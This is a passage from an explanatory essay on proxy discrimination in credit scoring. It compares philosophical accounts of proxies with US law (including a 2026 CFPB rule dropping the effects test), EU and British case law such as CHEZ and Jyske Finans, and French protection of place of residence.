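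The intent account misses both the ZIP code and the Facebook group. The philosopher Gabrielle Johnson proposes a historical account, in which a feature is a proxy if past discrimination explains why it picks out the people it does. Her account covers the ZIP code but probably misses the Facebook group, since people with a genetic disease would seek each other out even in a society that had never mistreated them.

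Hellman therefore asks whether we should treat a decision based on the ZIP code as if it were based on race, rather than whether the ZIP code is a proxy. If we should, the lender needs as strong a justification as it would for using race openly. The lender might have one, so calling the ZIP code a proxy in this sense does not settle whether using it is wrong.

Whether relying on a proxy counts as discrimination depends on how we define discrimination. On what Hellman calls the reasons view, people discriminate by race only if they themselves treat race as a reason for acting. On the causes view, it is enough that race caused the treatment. In her example, Jack sincerely rejects race as a criterion but unconsciously underrates a Black candidate, so he discriminates on the causes view but not on the reasons view. A machine learning program has no reasons of its own, so on the reasons view it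 can almost never discriminate by proxy unless a person instructs it to.

We also need to know why the law protects race but not, say, the first letter of a surname. Hellman, who holds the causes view, thinks the law protects traits such as race because treating people differently based on those traits is likely to demean them. A feature should then count as a proxy if using it carries a similar message. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a well-known women's college, sends much the same message as rejecting women, so Wellesley is a proxy for sex. A college that favours applicants whose parents have no degree, in order to admit more Black and Latino students, is not using a proxy for race, because the preference does not demean anyone in the way using race might. She thinks the bank's ZIP codes are a closer case but plausibly a proxy, because people still associate refusing loans by neighbourhood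 with redlining.

In this paper, Hellman does not defend her account of why traits are protected, and the account would be hard to use in an audit because a feature's message depends on whether anyone recognises it. In the earlier example of weak features adding up, an applicant's school, shop and surname gave a 90% probability of belonging to group B, compared with 80% from the address. Nobody associates that combination with an insult to group B, so it might not count as a proxy on Hellman's view, even though it reveals more than the address does. This problem does not affect her more general point that a dispute about whether a ZIP code is "really" a proxy is often a dispute about what discrimination law is for.

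*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that no formal property makes a variable a racial proxy, and that judges have always relied on their own intuitions about race. In the 1920s, the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was a "white person" who could become a citizen. The question put to the court described his caste, ancestry and birthplace, and the court decided that he was not white. The article argues that officials used such features not only as evidence of race but also to create the racial categories that they then described as natural.

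Modern courts are also inconsistent. They have called location and ancestry proxies for race but have declined to do so for pending criminal charges or hairstyles closely associated with Black people. The article mainly warns that programmers now make these choices, with little legal supervision, whenever they decide which variables a model may use. It also argues that statistical corrections probably do not avoid the problem. Removing the "racial" part of every input requires assuming that race can be separated from features that have helped define it. If a method looks only at results, someone must decide how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

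The three repayment patterns support part of this argument. We cannot tell from the lender's records which pattern is true, and even with full data we would have to decide whether the difference between the first and second patterns matters. But once a legislature or court has chosen a definition, the remaining questions are often factual, and an auditor with data on groups and repayment can tell the three patterns apart.

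### The American credit rule of 2026

American law distinguishes between disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, which means harming one group more through a neutral rule without sufficient justification. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. From 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Act, referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact.

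On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a rule amending Regulation B to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the effects test (CFPB, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Lenders remain liable for proxies they design or apply with intent to discriminate.

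The rest of the federal government uses a similar standard. Hellman quotes a July 2025 memorandum in which the attorney general told federal agencies that neutral criteria functioning as proxies are illegal "if designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on a protected characteristic.

An auditor of the town's lender could therefore measure the correlation of 0.6 and the 18-point gap correctly and still not establish a violation under the CFPB's reading of the Act. The auditor would also need evidence of why the lender used the ZIP code, such as internal messages, instructions to the model's builders, or a choice of areas that makes sense only as a way to avoid group B. If a program selected the ZIP code because it predicted repayment, such evidence may not exist.

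The word "advantaging" means the intent standard can also cover a lender that uses a proxy to help a group. Suppose a second lender learns about the 18-point gap and adds points for applicants in South so that more members of group B get loans. It is more exposed under this standard than the first lender, which never checked for a link between the feature and the group, because it chose the feature for that link. The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer loans to groups that would otherwise struggle to get them.

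### Arguments about the rule

The CFPB's main argument is that the Credit Act contains no words about effects. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect" in employment and "otherwise make unavailable" in housing. The Credit Act only prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. The CFPB compares this to a similarly plain prohibition in the employment age discrimination law, a provision that the court has said does not cover disparate impact.

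Opponents of the rule point to the history of the Act. When Congress extended it to race in 1976, a Senate report said that courts were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named the Supreme Court's main employment case on disparate impact as a guide. The CFPB replies that Congress enacts the words of a law, not the reports about it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, by the National Consumer Law Center, objects that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators, including the CFPB under three earlier administrations.

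The opponents' best comparison is a section of the Fair Housing Act that covers home loans. It forbids discrimination "because of" race and, like the Credit Act, does not mention effects, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that the court gave little explanation and that neighbouring provisions of the same law do mention effects. This answer is not fully convincing, because the age discrimination law also has a provision that does not mention effects next to one that does, and the court read those two differently. The neighbouring provisions alone therefore do not settle the question.

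People also disagree about what the effects test does in practice. The CFPB worries that lenders who fear liability will take race into account when designing their policies, which the Act is meant to prevent, and that they will avoid cheaper or more innovative methods because they cannot predict the effect on each group. Supporters of the CFPB's position add that lenders already have a commercial reason to lend to anyone who will repay. Opponents say that the test has become more important as lenders adopt complex models. The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to its position, and responded that policy cannot override the law.

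The supporters' commercial argument assumes that lenders know who will repay. In the town, a lender that treats everyone in South alike will refuse many reliable people there and never discover its mistake. The intent standard does not help these applicants, and the effects test might not have helped them much either. Tschantz notes that several scholars, including Prince and Schwarcz, expect companies to defend predictive models easily, since predicting repayment serves an obvious business purpose. The law professor James Grimmelmann and the epidemiologist Daniel Westreich would make the defence harder by requiring a company to explain why its model works, not just show that it does.

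It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The CFPB itself cites a 2024 Supreme Court decision under which courts, not agencies, have the last word on what a law means. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued in federal court in Massachusetts to stop the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

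### Mortgages and state law

The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act. If the town's lender offers mortgages, borrowers can still bring a disparate-impact claim under that Act. If it uses the same model and ZIP codes for car loans, and the gap is the same, the housing law does not apply, and the CFPB reads the Credit Act as not allowing disparate-impact claims.

For a housing claim, the Supreme Court requires the claimant to identify a policy that causes the gap between groups, not just show that the gap exists. In Tschantz's terms, the auditor has to show consequential use, for example by rerunning the model without the ZIP code and measuring how much the gap shrinks. The lender can then defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose.

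Federal agencies are now unlikely to bring disparate-impact claims, which leaves private claimants and the states to bring them. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing it in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

States can keep their own standards, but these face challenges too. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, and in September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike it down. Romero reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (2026) that the association argues the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices. This is also one of the CFPB's concerns. A national lender may have to look for unequal effects to comply with a state's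 rule, while avoiding any change that looks like an attempt to favour a group.

In their comments on the federal rule, several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own compliance, since other laws would continue to require it. Others wanted the CFPB to state that a statistical imbalance does not by itself prove disparate treatment.

### European law: the strength of the link

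European Union law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination, but draws the line differently. Direct discrimination does not require intent, and a company generally cannot justify it. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A company can justify it by showing that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

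Weerts and colleagues argue that relying on a proxy can be direct discrimination if it passes a two-step test. First, the proxy must have an "inextricable link" with the protected attribute, which is a demanding requirement. Second, the proxy must have significantly influenced the person's worse treatment, though it need not be the main cause. They offer the test as a guide to the clearest cases and warn that an algorithm that fails one or both steps could still be directly discriminatory.

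The EU's Court of Justice has found an inextricable link between pregnancy and sex, and between marriage and sexual orientation in a country where same-sex couples could not marry. It has never set a numerical threshold for such a link. British judges apply a stricter test, called exact correspondence, which requires everyone harmed by the criterion to have the protected attribute. Their standard example is a swimming pool that was free for people over the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 had to pay because of this difference, so the policy was direct sex discrimination, even though it did not affect other men.

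The EU test can be broader. In a case about workplace dress codes, the Court of Justice held that banning large religious, political and philosophical symbols could be direct discrimination on grounds of religion, because some religions require a head covering. Such a ban would also harm some people wearing political symbols, so the match between religion and harm from the ban was not exact.

Courts often assess the link between a criterion and a protected attribute by asking whether the person would have met the criterion "but for" the attribute. For example, a woman would not be pregnant but for her sex. Weerts and colleagues show the limits of this test with an employee who is dismissed for stealing from the changing room of a women-only gym. She would not have had access to the room but for her sex, yet her employer dismisses her because of the theft.

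A ZIP code will seldom pass the first step, the test of exact correspondence. In the town, 100 of the 500 people in South belong to group A, and the lender treats them the same as their neighbours. A rule that refused everyone in the hostel mentioned earlier would pass, because all 30 residents belonged to group B, but a court might still want a reason for the pattern. Weerts and colleagues found that all 23 people born in Laos in the Adult data were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander. They doubt that a court would accept the link, because there were so few people and no explanation of why a different race would have meant a different birthplace.

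In 2017, the Court of Justice ruled on a case about Jyske Finans, a Danish car lender that asked for extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The court held that a country of birth does not by itself show that someone belongs to a particular ethnic group. It is therefore difficult for an auditor to establish discrimination by relying on a strong link between place and ethnicity, however large the gap in results.

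### European law: the reason for choosing a district

A claimant can also show that the company chose the district for a reason connected with ethnicity. The leading case is CHEZ, which the Court of Justice decided in 2015. CHEZ, a Bulgarian electricity company, normally put customers' meters about 1.7 metres above the ground. In a district of the town of Dupnitsa where most residents were Roma, it put them on posts six to seven metres up, so people could not read their own meters. The company said it did this to prevent tampering and illegal connections.

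Anelia Nikolova, who brought the complaint, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma. The court held that she could still bring a claim, because she suffered from the same measure as her Roma neighbours. By the same reasoning, the 100 members of group A in the town's South district could also complain if the lender had marked down the district because of group B. They would count as additional victims, whereas under exact correspondence they count as errors in the evidence for discrimination.

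The court left the final decision to the Bulgarian judges. It said the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. Relevant evidence included that the company seemed to use high meters only in Roma districts and had suggested, without proof, that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering. It also mattered that the measure was compulsory and lasting, since it applied to every household, whether or not anyone there had interfered with a meter.

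The CHEZ test resembles the American intent standard, but a claimant can satisfy it more easily. Under EU rules on race, a claimant has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The company must then prove that there was none, so a company that keeps its reasons secret may lose. The claimant also does not have to show hostility, since a stereotype about who steals electricity can be a reason related to ethnicity.

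Even if the reason had nothing to do with ethnicity, the practice could still be indirect discrimination. In that case, the Bulgarian judges had to consider whether the company could have protected its meters in a less harmful way, and whether the benefit outweighed the humiliation and inconvenience for the whole district.

In December 2025 the Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to a Danish law on public housing, in case C-417/23. Under the law, a housing area with at least 1,000 residents counts as vulnerable if it does badly on two of four measures of deprivation: employment, crime, education and income. A vulnerable area moves into a stricter category if more than half of its residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Once an area has been in that category for five years, the housing association must cut the share of ordinary public family housing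 to 40%, for example by selling or demolishing homes, and tenants can lose their leases.

Under the Danish law, two areas can have the same levels of unemployment, crime, education and income, yet the one with more residents of non-Western origin faces stricter measures. This comparison is close to an attribute-flip test. Denmark could not explain the difference by deprivation, because the law measures deprivation separately.

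The harder question was whether "non-Western" refers to ethnic origin, since it covers people from many countries and the court had refused in Jyske Finans to equate birthplace with ethnicity. The court left the Danish judges to decide whether the law treats people differently because of the ethnic origin of most residents in an area. If it does, the law discriminates directly, and ethnically Danish tenants are affected too. If the criterion is neutral, the judges must consider whether it puts certain ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage and whether the measures are proportionate, taking into account the tenants' right to respect for their homes.

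The town's lender differs from both cases if its model simply learned that people in South repay less often. The natural claim against it in Europe would be indirect discrimination, which the Dutch government apologised for in the DUO case. The claimant would need to show the 18-point gap, and the lender would have to show that using the ZIP code was necessary and proportionate. DUO would have struggled to show this for its own rule because it had never tested it.

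### Britain

Britain's Equality Act 2010 follows the same structure. Under the exact correspondence test, the town's lender does not discriminate directly unless it had a racial reason for using postcodes. A claim of indirect discrimination is more likely to succeed. The Supreme Court made such claims easier in 2017, when it held that claimants have to show that a rule puts their group at a disadvantage but do not have to explain why. An auditor in Britain can therefore leave open whether group B repays less often because of income, district or something else. The reason becomes relevant when the lender tries to justify its rule.

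The table shows what an auditor would have to prove about the lender's use of the ZIP code under each approach.

| Law | What the auditor must show | Can the lender justify it? | Town's lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law, as the CFPB reads it | Intent to sort people by group | Generally not | No violation without evidence of intent |
| US housing law | The ZIP code causes a gap between groups | Yes | Open to challenge on mortgages |
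| EU direct discrimination, by link | An almost certain link with the group, and significant influence | Generally not | Link too weak |
| EU direct discrimination, by reason | Facts suggesting a reason related to ethnicity | Generally not | Depends on why it used the ZIP code |
| EU and British indirect discrimination | A particular disadvantage for the group | Yes, if proportionate | Must justify the gap |

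### When the address itself is protected

All of these approaches treat the ZIP code as a possible proxy for another attribute, but in France place of residence is itself protected. Parliament made it a prohibited ground of discrimination in 2014, largely because employers were rejecting applicants from poor suburbs. In 2016 it added "particular vulnerability" resulting from a person's economic situation. Refusing someone a job or a service on either ground can be a criminal offence.

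If the town's lender were in France, an auditor would not need to ask whether the ZIP code reveals the applicant's group. The lender uses residence directly, so the relevant gap would be the 30 points between North and South rather than the 18 points between the groups. The auditor would not have to estimate anyone's ethnicity, which is a considerable advantage because France restricts the collection of ethnic data. The 100 members of group A in South would have the same claim as their neighbours, and would not have to show that they suffered because of someone else's origin.

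Where the law forbids discrimination by place of residence, the applicant's school, the shop where she has a loyalty card and the location of her phone become suspect as proxies for residence. A lender that deleted the ZIP code but kept those features could still be discriminating by address, just as a lender can discriminate by race through proxies. Passing a test of conditional statistical parity by district would be no defence, because that test allows a lender to treat districts differently, which the law forbids.

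Under French law, a company providing goods or services can justify treating people differently by residence if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means. An insurer could therefore charge more for a house on a flood plain. The law does not allow this justification for differences based on ethnic origin. A company that used a district in place of ethnicity could face claims of both residence and ethnic discrimination, and the auditor would still need to know why it chose the district. The law also permits measures that favour residents of certain areas to promote equality, whereas such measures are suspect under the American intent standard when their purpose is to help a racial group.

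The protection against discrimination based on economic vulnerability is less suited to algorithms because it applies only when the vulnerability is apparent or known to the person who discriminates. A clerk who turns away a homeless customer knows that the customer is vulnerable, but a model may give a poor district lower scores because its residents are poor, without anyone at the company knowing a particular applicant's circumstances.

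Elsewhere, protection is usually narrower. Quebec's human rights charter covers "social condition", which courts have applied to people on welfare. The US Credit Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants because their income comes from public assistance, but it does not protect socioeconomic status in general. The EU's equality directives do not cover social status, and it is not a protected characteristic in Britain, although public bodies in Scotland and Wales must consider socioeconomic disadvantage when making strategic decisions.

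Where the law does not protect economic status, a lender may be able to defend its use of ZIP codes by saying that they indicate poverty and not race. In the town, if low income explains the lower repayment in South, that would move the lender from the second row of the repayment table towards the first. It could be a good defence under Prince and Schwarcz's definition. In France, a lender that gave the same explanation would be admitting that it had used one protected attribute to estimate another.
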